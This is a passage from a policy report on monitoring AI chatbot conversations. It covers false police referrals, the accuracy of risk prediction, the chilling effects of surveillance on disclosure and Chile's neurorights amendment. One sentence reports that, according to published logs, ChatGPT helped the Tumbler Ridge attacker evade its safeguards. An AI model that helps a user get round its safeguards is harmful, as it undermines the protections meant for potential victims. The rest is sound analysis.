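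OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in a quarter are far below the 10,810 in the loose row and much closer to the 370 in the strictest row. This suggests that OpenAI applies a strict test, though the number could also be low because few dangerous users write about their plans. The count doesn't show how many referrals were correct. If 7.5% were, that would be 15 referrals. If all 200 were correct and there were 1,000 dangerous users, OpenAI missed 800 of them.

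Germany's federal police found that nearly half of the roughly 205,000 reports of child abuse material they received from providers through the US clearinghouse in 2024 were not criminally relevant under German law. Such material is easier to recognise than a plan to kill, so referrals based on a reviewer's reading of someone's intentions are probably not much more accurate, although the threshold for making one is higher.

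Better software would make a much larger share of referrals correct. If a scan kept the 90% catch rate and wrongly flagged just 0.001% of harmless users, 89% of referrals would be correct. Models that consider a whole conversation are certainly better at this than programs that look for key phrases. But the text itself may limit their accuracy, because they can only use what the user has written, and the San Francisco man's messages might have been identical if he had meant them.

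### How well clinicians and algorithms predict

Therapists and emergency doctors can meet the person and ask questions, and their predictions are still poor. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) pooled 70 studies of scales used to identify high-risk patients. Of the people the scales rated as high risk, 5.5% later died by suicide and about 26% harmed themselves. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies of psychiatric patients and found that about 5% of those rated high risk died by suicide over an average of nearly five years. Almost half of the suicides were among patients rated lower risk.

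Machine learning hasn't solved the problem of predicting suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering more than 35 million medical records. Of the people the algorithms classed as high risk, only 6% died by suicide and fewer than 20% returned to health services for self-harm. The algorithms were good at recognising people who would not come to harm, but that is easy when very few people do.

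Tools for predicting violence have produced better results, but in high-risk groups. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), a review of such tools, found that 41% of the people judged to be at moderate or high risk of violence later committed a violent offence. The people studied were psychiatric patients, prisoners and others whom courts or clinics had already singled out, and about a quarter of them offended again. The same tools would have a far lower positive predictive value in a population where one person in a million is dangerous.

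Clinicians' unaided judgement did less well in an older study. Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, followed 357 patients whom clinicians in a psychiatric emergency department thought likely to be violent, and matched them with 357 who had not caused concern. Over six months, 53% of the patients who had worried the clinicians were violent, compared with 36% of the others. The clinicians predicted violence better than chance overall, but not among women.

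Chat reviewers might have one advantage over these clinicians, because people tell chatbots things they hide from doctors. But the clinical studies counted anything that happened over months or years, while a reviewer looking for imminent danger has to predict what someone will do within days. The chance that any given person will act in so short a time is much smaller.

### Spotting a crisis is easier than predicting an act

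A provider's alarms would be correct more often if it only wanted to know whether a user is expressing suicidal thoughts now. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, which is 1,500 times the base rate in the violence example. If a scan again caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, about 57% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is about 1.25 million messages a day if people send 2.5 billion. Its estimate for psychosis or mania was 0.01% of messages.

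An alarm counts as correct here if the user wrote something suicidal, whether or not they go on to attempt suicide. At the World Health Organization's 2021 rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would have roughly 2,000 suicides a week. Even if all 2,000 were among the 1.8 million users who now show signs of planning each week, about one in 900 of the people flagged would die that week. This estimate is crude because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world, but only a very large correction would make the ratio high.

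The same scan can be accurate enough to justify one response but not another. Showing a helpline number to a million people who wrote about suicide does them little harm, even if nearly all of them would have survived without it. Sending officers to their homes would do more harm.

Tests of language models have mostly measured whether a model recognises a crisis or responds well to it, not whether it can predict who will act. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians sort 30 invented questions about suicide by risk, then put each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the three directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest. For the questions in between, the chatbots' willingness to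 answer did not meaningfully track the clinicians' ratings. The models are now old, but monitoring needs the most help with these intermediate cases, because the extremes are easy.

In OpenAI's own test, published with its October 2025 estimates, GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians wrote and applied the standard, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A model that matched the average clinician perfectly would still have the low predictive values that Carter and Spittal found, unless it learned from what later happened to users, which providers seldom know. OpenAI could ask the police about its 200 referrals, but it has no obvious way to follow up on the conversations that its reviewers dismissed.

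### What a false alarm costs

The least harmful false alarm is a conversation that a reviewer reads and dismisses. The user never finds out and loses only privacy, though this loss affects the most people. The harm increases quickly when the response goes beyond review.

False alarms can get past both software and human review. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the images, a reviewer at the company judged them abusive, and Google closed his account and reported him, as Hill reported for The New York Times in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). The police searched his location history, messages and internet searches, which exposed much of his private life, before clearing him. Google still refused to restore his account, and he lost his emails, contacts, photographs and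 phone number.

A welfare check, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe, can end with the officers killing that person. The Washington Post counted 178 people whom US police shot dead from 2019 to 2021 after a call asking the police to help them, or about 60 a year. Police make a very large number of such visits, so the risk in any one of them is low. But a mistake is more likely when a violent chat prompts the visit, because the officer expects an armed and dangerous person, and a user who had no idea that anyone was reading does not expect the officer.

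Involuntary hospitalisation is the other common response to someone who seems dangerous, and there is good evidence that it can harm people in borderline cases. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied evaluations for involuntary commitment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors there commit patients much more readily than others, and which doctor a patient sees is close to random, so the study could compare similar people who were and were not hospitalised. Among patients on whom doctors would disagree, hospitalisation nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months, and nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime.

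This result applies to patients whose commitment is a judgement call. It doesn't show that hospitalization harms people in obvious danger, because nearly every doctor would commit them and the method can't measure the effect on them. Most of the extra people caught by a looser monitoring threshold will also be judgement calls, since users with clear plans will trigger a strict one. Generalizing from a county's patients to a chatbot's users is a large step, though, because somebody had already asked for an evaluation of every patient in the study.

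An arrest can harm someone even if the case collapses. The Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody without being charged. The Florida analyst's employer dismissed him after learning of the accusations, months before he could have cleared his name if he had been innocent. Mistaken referrals also take up police time. At the loose setting in the table, officers would investigate about 12 harmless people for every dangerous one, and they would probably treat new reports less urgently as more of them turned out to be nothing.

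### Can one true alarm outweigh many false ones?

Supporters of monitoring can accept all of this and still think a 7.5% success rate is good. We evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are nearly always false, and doctors tolerate many false alarms in screening. Welch and Passow (2014) estimated in *Quantifying the Benefits and Harms of Screening Mammography* that among 1,000 American women screened annually for a decade from age 50, 0.3 to 3.2 avoid dying of breast cancer and 490 to 670 have at least one false alarm. That is at least 150 women with a false alarm for every death avoided.

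Monitoring could plausibly do as well. Suppose that one correct referral in ten prevents a death. The loose setting would then save 81 lives and make 10,000 mistaken referrals, or about 120 per life saved. If one mistaken referral in a thousand led to a death, which is probably too pessimistic, monitoring would cause 10 deaths, far fewer than the 81 it prevented. Tumbler Ridge illustrates the argument, since eight people died there and a referral would have been almost no burden to OpenAI.

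But that average combines two different trade-offs. Moving from the strictest setting to the middle one saves 27 more lives and adds 900 mistaken referrals, or about 33 per life saved. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one saves another 27 lives but adds 9,000 mistaken referrals, or about 333 per life saved. Someone could reasonably support the first move and oppose the second. After a tragedy, companies mostly face pressure to loosen the setting, because a missed killer makes headlines. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sees this pressure growing as AI companies become more hated, and expects them to report some people who "shouldn't be targeted at all", as quoted by Common Dreams.

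Monitoring also differs from mammograms in two ways. A woman chooses to be screened and benefits if the test finds something, whereas a user whom a provider refers did not choose it and bears the burden of protecting somebody else. A false alarm in a clinic usually leads to another scan or a biopsy, but in monitoring it may lead to an arrest. Providers and police have partial control over this second difference. If a trained crisis worker phoned the user before any officer visited, 12 mistaken referrals for every correct one might be tolerable, but that ratio is much harder to defend when arrest is the usual first step.

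## Does being watched make people confide less?

Being watched probably makes people confide less, though the size of the effect seems to depend more on what they expect to happen to them afterwards than on the watching itself. Fear of monitoring could affect anyone with something painful to say, not only the people whom monitoring wrongly flags. If someone never types a suicidal thought, neither the chatbot nor the provider can respond to it.

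Researchers have tested three claims that are easy to confuse, mostly in studies without chatbots. The first is that people confide more in a machine when they think nobody is listening. The second is that people read, search and say less once they know about surveillance. The third, and most serious, is that people hide suicidal or violent thoughts because they fear the consequences.

### Does it matter whether anyone is listening?

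Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), had people answer an animated interviewer's questions about their symptoms and their lives. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. They told both groups that they would stay anonymous. The researchers separately varied who was really in control, so some people who thought they were talking to software were talking to a person.

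People who believed a computer was in control scored 16.5 on a scale of fear of being judged, compared with 18.6 for those who believed someone was listening. They also did less to make themselves look good. Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either score. The paper gives the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.4, which psychologists usually call small to moderate.

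The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited 239 people but analysed only 154, partly because they dropped everyone who hadn't believed what they were told, so the two groups were no longer fully randomised. They also measured how afraid people felt rather than how much they disclosed. A journal article on the same work, also from 2014, partly addresses the second problem, because outside observers rated the people who believed they were talking to a computer as more willing to disclose.

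One participant who had heard about the person in the other room complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." This is the closest the experiment comes to showing how a chatbot user feels about human review. But the participant knew someone was listening live, whereas a provider's reviewer reads a conversation later, if at all. Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey method in which people write their answer and seal it in an envelope before the interviewer can see it. They know that someone will eventually read it, but they are still more honest than when they answer aloud. So a later reader may inhibit people less than a live listener, at least when the answers can't get them into trouble.

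Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) found in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* that US service members who had just returned from Afghanistan reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form, where their answers go on their military record and can get them into trouble. They also reported more to the interviewer than on an anonymous version of the form, so an interviewer that seemed to listen may have helped as well. In a second, larger group, the result only approached statistical significance.

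Research on language models has mostly examined what people disclose, and has seldom tested whether being watched changes it. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analysed conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers collect their chats. These users still wrote about their sexual preferences and drug habits, and nearly half of their translation requests contained information that could identify someone. This suggests that a notice alone stops few people from confiding, though some had probably agreed without taking in the terms.

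### Reading and searching after the 2013 revelations

In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from large internet companies. Hundreds of millions of people learned at about the same time that someone might be watching what they did online, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

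Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined 81 million views, over 32 months, of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US government associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance than before. Penney fitted separate trend lines to the two periods to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline. He estimated an immediate drop of just under 25%, excluding the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had twice caused spikes in its traffic.

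Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month, so surveillance might explain only about 10 percentage points of this drop. Even that may be too high. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) notes that the article counts included only desktop views, while readers were moving to their phones. Penney's figure for the whole site covered all platforms, so the move to phones could by itself have made the terrorism articles appear to lose more readers than the rest of the site.

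Penney also used comparison groups whose counts came from the same source, which avoids this problem. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by 26%, and views of articles on US security agencies fell by 19%. After he corrected for the way each month's traffic resembles the month before, the figures were 25% and 7%. The gap between the groups is 7 points without this correction and 18 with it. Both gaps are consistent with a chilling effect, but its size is uncertain.

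It's also unclear how long the effect lasted. Penney found that views went from rising each month to falling, but his data stop in August 2014. In an informal extension of the series to 2019, growth returned to roughly its earlier rate. Penney acknowledges that he had no true control group and that readers may have found the same information elsewhere.

The comparable study of searches found a smaller effect. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) tracked 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries on Google Trends, which measures how popular a search is relative to others. People rated how likely each term was to get them in trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. US searches for terms that might interest the government fell by about 5%. Tucker had expected no change, she said in *Catherine Tucker on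 Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). News sites reported that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (StatsChat, 2014) called "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

For chatbots, the personally embarrassing search terms are more relevant than the ones about terrorism, and the results for them are mixed. People outside the United States searched less for terms such as "eating disorder", but according to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches.

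A change in Google's own data practices is a closer parallel, because chatbot providers are also companies. In March 2012, Google began combining each user's data across its services. Sensitive searches then fell by an estimated 3% to 7% relative to ordinary ones for a month or two, with the largest drop in searches about health. This suggests that people respond to a company's handling of their data as well as to a government's, but only slightly and briefly.

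These studies may understate the effect on people who expect monitoring to single them out. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Tucker describes the sceptics' argument that a driver who panics at the sight of a police car may not care about mass surveillance, because the car signals interest in that driver in particular. Scanning every conversation is more like mass surveillance, but a news report that the police arrested someone over a chat is more like seeing the car, especially for a reader who has written something similar.

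Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, reports that some participants in his research posted less, expressed fewer emotions and chose more "appropriate" language when they knew he was monitoring their social media use. He expects chatbot users who feel watched to do the same. That is a reasonable guess, though people post on social media for an audience, so they may already have been more guarded there than with a chatbot.

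### Fear of what happens next

The effect looks much larger when people expect someone to act on what they say. Blanchard and Farber, in *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent cited unwanted practical consequences outside therapy, above all being forced into hospital. Shame and embarrassment were secondary reasons. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

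Many of these clients believed that admitting even to mild suicidal thoughts would put them in hospital, which is generally untrue. The therapist's actual threshold therefore mattered less than the one the client imagined. Chatbot users know even less about when a provider will act, because the large providers don't publish their thresholds. Someone with a passing violent thought may therefore assume that a single sentence will bring the police, and keep quiet about something the provider would never have reported.

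Blanchard and Farber's sample was only 66 people, all of whom had concealed their thoughts, so the 70% is a share of concealers, not of all clients. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017), the dissertation behind the paper, adds that men and minority clients were under-represented. This is a serious gap because men die by suicide far more often than women and some minority groups have more reason to fear the police.

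Other studies show that concealment is common. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy reports that in earlier work by Blanchard and Farber, 31% of clients had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. Life in Mind, an Australian suicide prevention organisation, summarises a survey of 513 people aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. 39% of them had never told the professional about the thoughts.

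People also give different answers to different listeners. Patients have disclosed suicidal thoughts to research assistants more often than to their clinicians (10.4% versus 5.6%). *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them on the phone less than 24 hours later. Some may have felt better by then, but probably not most.

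Fear is only one reason people don't report suicidal thoughts. For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a health questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Some had feared stigma, overreaction or losing control over what happened to them. Others said they had not been suicidal when they filled in the form, and some had made an unplanned attempt after drinking heavily. For these patients, neither frankness with a chatbot nor accurate scanning of their conversations would have helped much, because they had nothing to disclose beforehand.

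Crisis lines face the same dilemma as providers, since some send emergency services without the caller's consent. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould, Lake et al., 2016) examined 491 calls in which the counselor judged the caller to be in imminent danger. Counselors sent help without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of these calls. The study includes only people who called, so it can't show how many others didn't call because they feared this. Trans Lifeline, a US peer-support line, promises not to call emergency services without the caller's consent because it believes its callers have good reason to fear those services.

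There is less direct evidence for violent thoughts than for suicidal ones. The best-known research uses homicide rates in states that require therapists to warn potential victims, which are an indirect measure of what patients held back.

Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025) discusses a New York Times essay by Laura Reiley, whose daughter told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before killing herself. Her daughter hid those thoughts from her therapist, and Reiley wondered whether fear of involuntary commitment was the reason. Monitoring might have saved her if someone had acted on what she told ChatGPT, but she might not have told it if she had thought doing so could lead to commitment.

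### People who worry and write anyway

Yet people still disclose a great deal despite the worries they express. Among the companion users in the Elon survey, far more were open with AI than trusted their chats to stay private. In Cisco's 2024 Consumer Privacy Survey, 84% of people who used generative AI were concerned that what they entered could become public, but about 30% had still entered personal or confidential information. After the Snowden revelations, the share of German internet users who mistrusted how governments and companies handle data was nine percentage points higher than in 2011, but only a minority said they had changed how they managed their own data.

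One explanation is that people don't think of feelings as sensitive data. The Americans whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed tended to see less risk in disclosing emotions than in disclosing their finances or location. The researchers call this "intangible vulnerability". They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material, so they were less likely to attract people who already worried about it.

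If this is right, many users confide without thinking of it as a risk, and they might behave differently after reading about an arrest. Anvari and Wehbe (2025), in *Therapeutic AI and the Hidden Risks of Over-Disclosure*, argue that chatbots' conversational style gives people a false sense of privacy. They propose, but haven't tested, software on the user's device that would spot personal details and ask whether to rephrase or continue. Holding back is sometimes sensible, since a user who leaves out a friend's name can still get help with the friendship.

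ChatGPT's growth doesn't settle whether monitoring makes people confide less. It has gained hundreds of millions of weekly users since OpenAI's disclosure of police referrals caused an outcry, but the people most likely to stop confiding are too few to affect that total. If everyone who shows signs of suicidal planning had stopped using ChatGPT, it would have lost only about 0.15% of its weekly users. Most people in that group would probably keep using it for things like recipes and homework, without mentioning that they want to die.

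None of the studies discussed here measured what chatbot users wrote after they were told about a policy of referring people to the police. OpenAI could check its own records to see whether the share of conversations about suicide or violence fell after its August 2025 post or after widely reported arrests. A fall would be hard to interpret, since ChatGPT's users and OpenAI's counting methods have both changed, but it would be better evidence than Wikipedia traffic.

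### How much silence would cancel the benefit?

Without that evidence, a simple model can at least show how far monitoring could reduce confiding before it did more harm than good. All the numbers are illustrative.

The model covers people who are at risk of serious harm and who would confide in a chatbot if nobody monitored it. Confiding alone averts the harm with probability *a*, perhaps because writing calms the person or because the chatbot persuades them to ring a friend. Monitoring detects the danger with probability *s*, and the intervention that follows works with probability *p*. Monitoring also deters a share *q* of these people from confiding, and the model assumes that they get no help.

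Without monitoring, a share *a* of them avoid harm. With it, someone who still confides avoids harm with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*sp*, since monitoring only adds something when confiding alone has failed. Only 1 − *q* of them still confide, so monitoring averts more harm than it prevents people from avoiding if

(1 − *q*)(*a* + (1 − *a*)*sp*) > *a*,

which is the same as

*q* < 1 − *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*sp*).

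Suppose that confiding alone helps one in ten people at risk avoid harm, that monitoring detects half of the remaining cases among those who confide, and that intervention works 40% of the time. Of 100 people at risk, 10 avoid harm without monitoring, and 28 avoid it with monitoring if everyone still confides. If 40 stop confiding, about 17 still avoid harm, so monitoring remains worthwhile. Monitoring and not monitoring prevent equal harm when about 64% stop confiding.

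If confiding helps 30 in 100 people, and detection and intervention each succeed only 20% of the time, monitoring raises the number who avoid harm from 30 to about 33. That gain disappears if monitoring leads more than 8.5% of people to stop confiding.

| Confiding alone works (*a*) | Monitoring detects (*s*) | Intervention works (*p*) | Avoid harm without monitoring, per 100 | Avoid harm with monitoring if nobody falls silent, per 100 | Share falling silent at which the gain disappears |
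|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 10 | 28 | 64% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 10 | 14 | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% | 30 | 44 | 32% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 30 | 33 | 8.5% |

The evidence on silence doesn't clearly favour either side. If people at risk react as searchers and Wikipedia readers did, perhaps 5% to 10% would fall silent, and monitoring would do more good than harm in the first three rows and about as much good as harm in the last. If they react as therapy clients do, the share could be much higher. Suppose that 70% of the young Australians who had never told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts kept quiet for the same reason as Blanchard and Farber's clients, fear of the consequences. Then about 27% of young people with suicidal thoughts would be hiding them for that reason. This crude figure combines two different groups, but at that level monitoring would clearly do more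 good than harm in the first row and far more harm than good in the last.

The model's assumption that silent people get no help is too pessimistic, because some would tell a friend or a doctor instead. If they avoided harm this way half as often as they would have by confiding in the chatbot, the limit in the last row would rise from 8.5% to about 16%. If they avoided it just as often, monitoring could silence almost everyone and still do more good than harm. That seems unlikely, since the people in Blanchard and Farber's study already had a therapist and still said nothing.

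Confiding may also do less good than the model assumes, or even cause harm. *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot* (Ho, Hancock and Miner, 2018) found that 98 people benefited about equally from disclosing to what they believed was a chatbot or a person, but those conversations were short and supervised. If the published logs are accurate, ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge attacker evade its safeguards. Several families have also sued AI companies over suicides. If confiding does no good, people in the model lose nothing by staying silent.

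The model's other omissions make monitoring look better than it is. Intervention can do harm, as it apparently did to the borderline patients whom Pennsylvania doctors committed to hospital. If intervention harms more people than it helps, monitoring fails even if nobody confides less. The model also ignores the harm that false alarms do to people who were never at risk, and false alarms could far outnumber true ones. It also puts no value on privacy itself.

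People may also become vague before they become silent. A man in danger who writes only that he is "a bit low" is still using the chatbot, but neither the scan nor the chatbot is likely to detect the danger. In the model, his vagueness lowers both *s* and *a*, even though he hasn't joined the silent group. People with a definite plan may be the quickest to hide it, in which case the users who keep confiding would be those who need help least.

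When a user might hurt someone else, the user's silence leaves the potential victim worse off if the chatbot would have calmed the user or a reviewer would have warned the police. But monitoring is meant to discourage some conversations, since a user who stops asking a chatbot for help with an attack loses a source of help. Providers can't easily deter people who are planning attacks without also deterring people who are frightened by their own thoughts of violence.

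Finally, *q* isn't fixed. Many people at risk probably don't know that anyone might read what they write, and the woman arrested in Florida apparently didn't. Monitoring may therefore work unusually well in its first years, before news of arrests leads more users to expect it.

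## What do neurorights protect, and would Chile's amendment cover a chat log?

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind, mainly against technology that records or alters brain activity. They probably don't protect a chat log, even in Chile, the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. But Chile's amendment covers information that comes from brain activity, which, taken literally, would include everything a person types.

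### Two proposals from 2017

Scholars were calling for such rights in the early 2000s. Wrye Sententia, for example, argued for a right "to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process", according to Ienca's *On Neurorights* (2021). The current debate dates from two articles published in 2017.

*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed four human rights. Cognitive liberty would let people refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology, which connects directly to the nervous system to record or change its activity. Mental privacy would protect information from their brains. Mental integrity would protect them from others altering their mental states without consent, and psychological continuity would protect their sense of remaining the same person over time.

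Seven months later, Yuste and Goering (2017) published *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* with colleagues from a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and engineers that had met at Columbia University. They raised concerns about privacy, identity and agency, the enhancement of mental abilities, and bias. The NeuroRights Foundation now campaigns for five rights. According to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*, three of them protect mental privacy, identity and free will, and the other two concern equal access to mental enhancement and safeguards against bias.

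Mental privacy is the right that bears most directly on who may read a chat log. Ienca and Andorno define it more narrowly than this report does, as protection for brain information "recorded by a neurodevice". They are concerned that a company or government could use brain signals from a headset or scanner without the person's permission. In one experiment they describe, people secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers identified the choice from brain scans with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

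They also count getting into stored brain recordings, for example in a headset company's cloud, as a violation, even if no one goes near the person's head. A provider's reviewer who reads old conversations does something similar, but with stored text.

### Why brain data might need its own right

Ienca and Andorno argue that people normally filter what they disclose, for example by deciding what to put on a website and who gets their phone number. A brain recording can bypass this filter because it may contain things the person can't control or doesn't know about. They add that brain information is hard to separate from the neural activity that produces it, so a law that protects only information people have already shared would come too late.

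A typed message is close to the opposite case. The writer chose the words, and perhaps deleted a franker version first, so this argument doesn't cover what users deliberately write. It may cover what software infers from those messages. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for recipes at four in the morning, several nights running, for smaller portions each time. If a program infers from these requests that he is depressed and living alone, he never chose to disclose that.

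Yuste and Goering also note that companies can learn about minds without brain recordings. They cite research suggesting that typing patterns could help doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease earlier. They warn that brain data from willing people, combined with searches and other records, could support "good enough" conclusions about people who refuse to share their own. They say their concerns apply to AI as well as neurotechnology.

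Their remedy would be hard to apply to safety monitoring, though. They want companies to collect no neural data unless the person explicitly agrees, after learning who will use it, for what and for how long. Someone planning an attack would not agree. Advance consent is more promising for users who fear they may become suicidal, since some of them might want a provider to step in.

Ienca and Andorno don't treat mental privacy as absolute, unlike the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who has argued that nobody should ever probe a mind against its owner's will, even with a court order. They see some reason to allow compulsory brain scans under a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed or is planning a serious crime. They are less sure about scans that would amount to forcing a suspect to testify against himself.

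If Ienca and Andorno's standard applied to chat logs, current safety monitoring would fail it. A provider scans everybody's conversations before it has grounds to suspect anyone, and no judge approves the human review that follows. Ienca and Andorno quote a *Star Trek* novel in which Captain Kirk wants a telepath to read a group of visitors' minds to find a spy. His assistant objects that finding one guilty person would probably mean invading the privacy of many innocent ones. The objection is much stronger for chat monitoring, where the base rate is one in a million.

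### What Chile added to its constitution

Five Chilean senators proposed a constitutional amendment in October 2020, along with an ordinary bill to supply the details. The leading sponsor, Guido Girardi, is a doctor who had been working with Yuste. The amendment's original text would have forbidden anyone from using technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's integrity without consent.

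The wording changed a good deal over the following months, according to Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), the official record of the bill's passage. The government suggested a general sentence about science serving people that did not mention the brain. Girardi wanted the constitution's privacy clause to include a right to "mental intimacy" and to the protection of "neuronal data". Government staff and senators' advisers then combined the proposals, and their compromise included the phrase about information coming from brain activity.

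The amendment became law in October 2021 and added a paragraph to Article 19 No. 1, which protects life and physical and psychological integrity. The new paragraph requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. Legislation is to set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for its use on people, and "must especially protect brain activity, as well as the information coming from it" (*información proveniente de ella*). Congress strengthened this duty from an earlier Senate version, which would only have required legislation to "tend towards" such protection.

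Congress has not passed the ordinary bill, and Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, think it is unlikely to be revived. They report objections that the bill's definition of neurotechnology was broad enough to threaten established treatments such as electroconvulsive therapy. The bill would also have barred brain–computer interfaces for patients who can't give consent, some of whom have no other way to communicate. Chile therefore has a constitutional duty to protect brain information but lacks the statute meant to explain what that duty requires.

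### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi, by then a former senator, brought the first test case himself. He bought an Insight, a wireless headband with sensors that record the brain's electrical activity, from the San Francisco company Emotiv, and it arrived in March 2022. He accepted the company's terms and used the free licence. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and the licence didn't let him export them.

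He argued that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification, surveillance and the sale of his brain data. He also complained that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a user closed their account. He asked the courts to make the company change its privacy policy, stop selling the device in Chile until it did, and delete his data.

Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented and that the risks to him were hypothetical. It added that the Insight was not a medical device, that users could withdraw consent, and that the company followed the European Union's data protection rules. It also said the research data was anonymous and therefore fell outside Chilean data protection law. The Santiago appeals court rejected Girardi's claim in May 2023.

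Chile's Supreme Court reversed the decision in August of that year (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023). It found violations of two of the four constitutional guarantees Girardi had invoked: physical and psychological integrity (Article 19 No. 1) and privacy (Article 19 No. 4). Relying on a Chilean law about scientific research on human beings, the court held that customers who accept a product's terms have not agreed to research, which needs specific consent that states the purpose of the research. It also held that the authorities had to examine this kind of technology before it was sold in Chile.

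The order was narrower than Girardi had requested. Emotiv had to delete his recordings, and the public health institute and the customs service had to evaluate the Insight. The court didn't ban the device or rewrite the privacy policy.

The evaluation changed little. Bravo (2024), a legal scholar who criticises the court for overriding expert agencies, reports that the health institute again concluded that the Insight was not a medical device, and that four outside specialists agreed. The customs service still held that the institute was responsible for the classification. The institute also pointed out that the health ministry's regional office, not the institute, enforces the research law on which the court had relied. The court had counted a missing customs certificate against the product, but according to Bravo, Girardi was supposed to obtain it as the buyer.

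Bravo thinks the institute's finding defeats the judgment's central argument, because a device that isn't medical can't be a tool for research on human beings. This doesn't follow, because Emotiv itself acknowledged using customers' data for scientific research, and the court's point about consent concerned that use. Bravo has a stronger objection, which is that the judges never explained why the agencies' original classification was wrong.

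Chatbot providers also study their users' conversations, so they should take the point about consent seriously. It's doubtful that Chile's research law covers an analysis of chat logs, but if it did, the same reasoning would apply. That reasoning is less useful against safety monitoring, because a provider that flags a threat isn't doing research.

### Would the amendment cover a chat log?

Suppose a woman in Valparaíso tells a chatbot that she sometimes wishes her mother would die. The software flags the message and a reviewer reads it. She brings the same kind of constitutional claim as Girardi, arguing that the provider failed to protect information coming from her brain activity. The Emotiv judgment doesn't settle her case, because Girardi's data came from a headset and would be covered under any reading of the amendment.

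Read literally, the amendment supports her. It mentions no device or recording, and the drafters adopted wording broader than the "neuronal data" in Girardi's proposal. The science minister's chief of staff told the Senate committee that they wanted a general rule for every possible case. Lorena Donoso, a professor of law and technology, welcomed this and advised against adding the word "mental", because courts might then conclude that the text covered only neurorights.

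The Supreme Court's judgment also helps her somewhat. The court called the new paragraph a direct mandate of protection, although the paragraph's wording mostly instructs legislators. It also quoted the senators' concern about a world in which people voluntarily transfer data to systems they don't control, which fits chatbot use well.

But the literal reading is far too broad, because shopping lists, tax returns and signatures also come from brain activity. If all information that people produce deserved special protection, the word "especially" would add nothing, and legislators would have to apply the same rules to a shopping list as to a brain scan.

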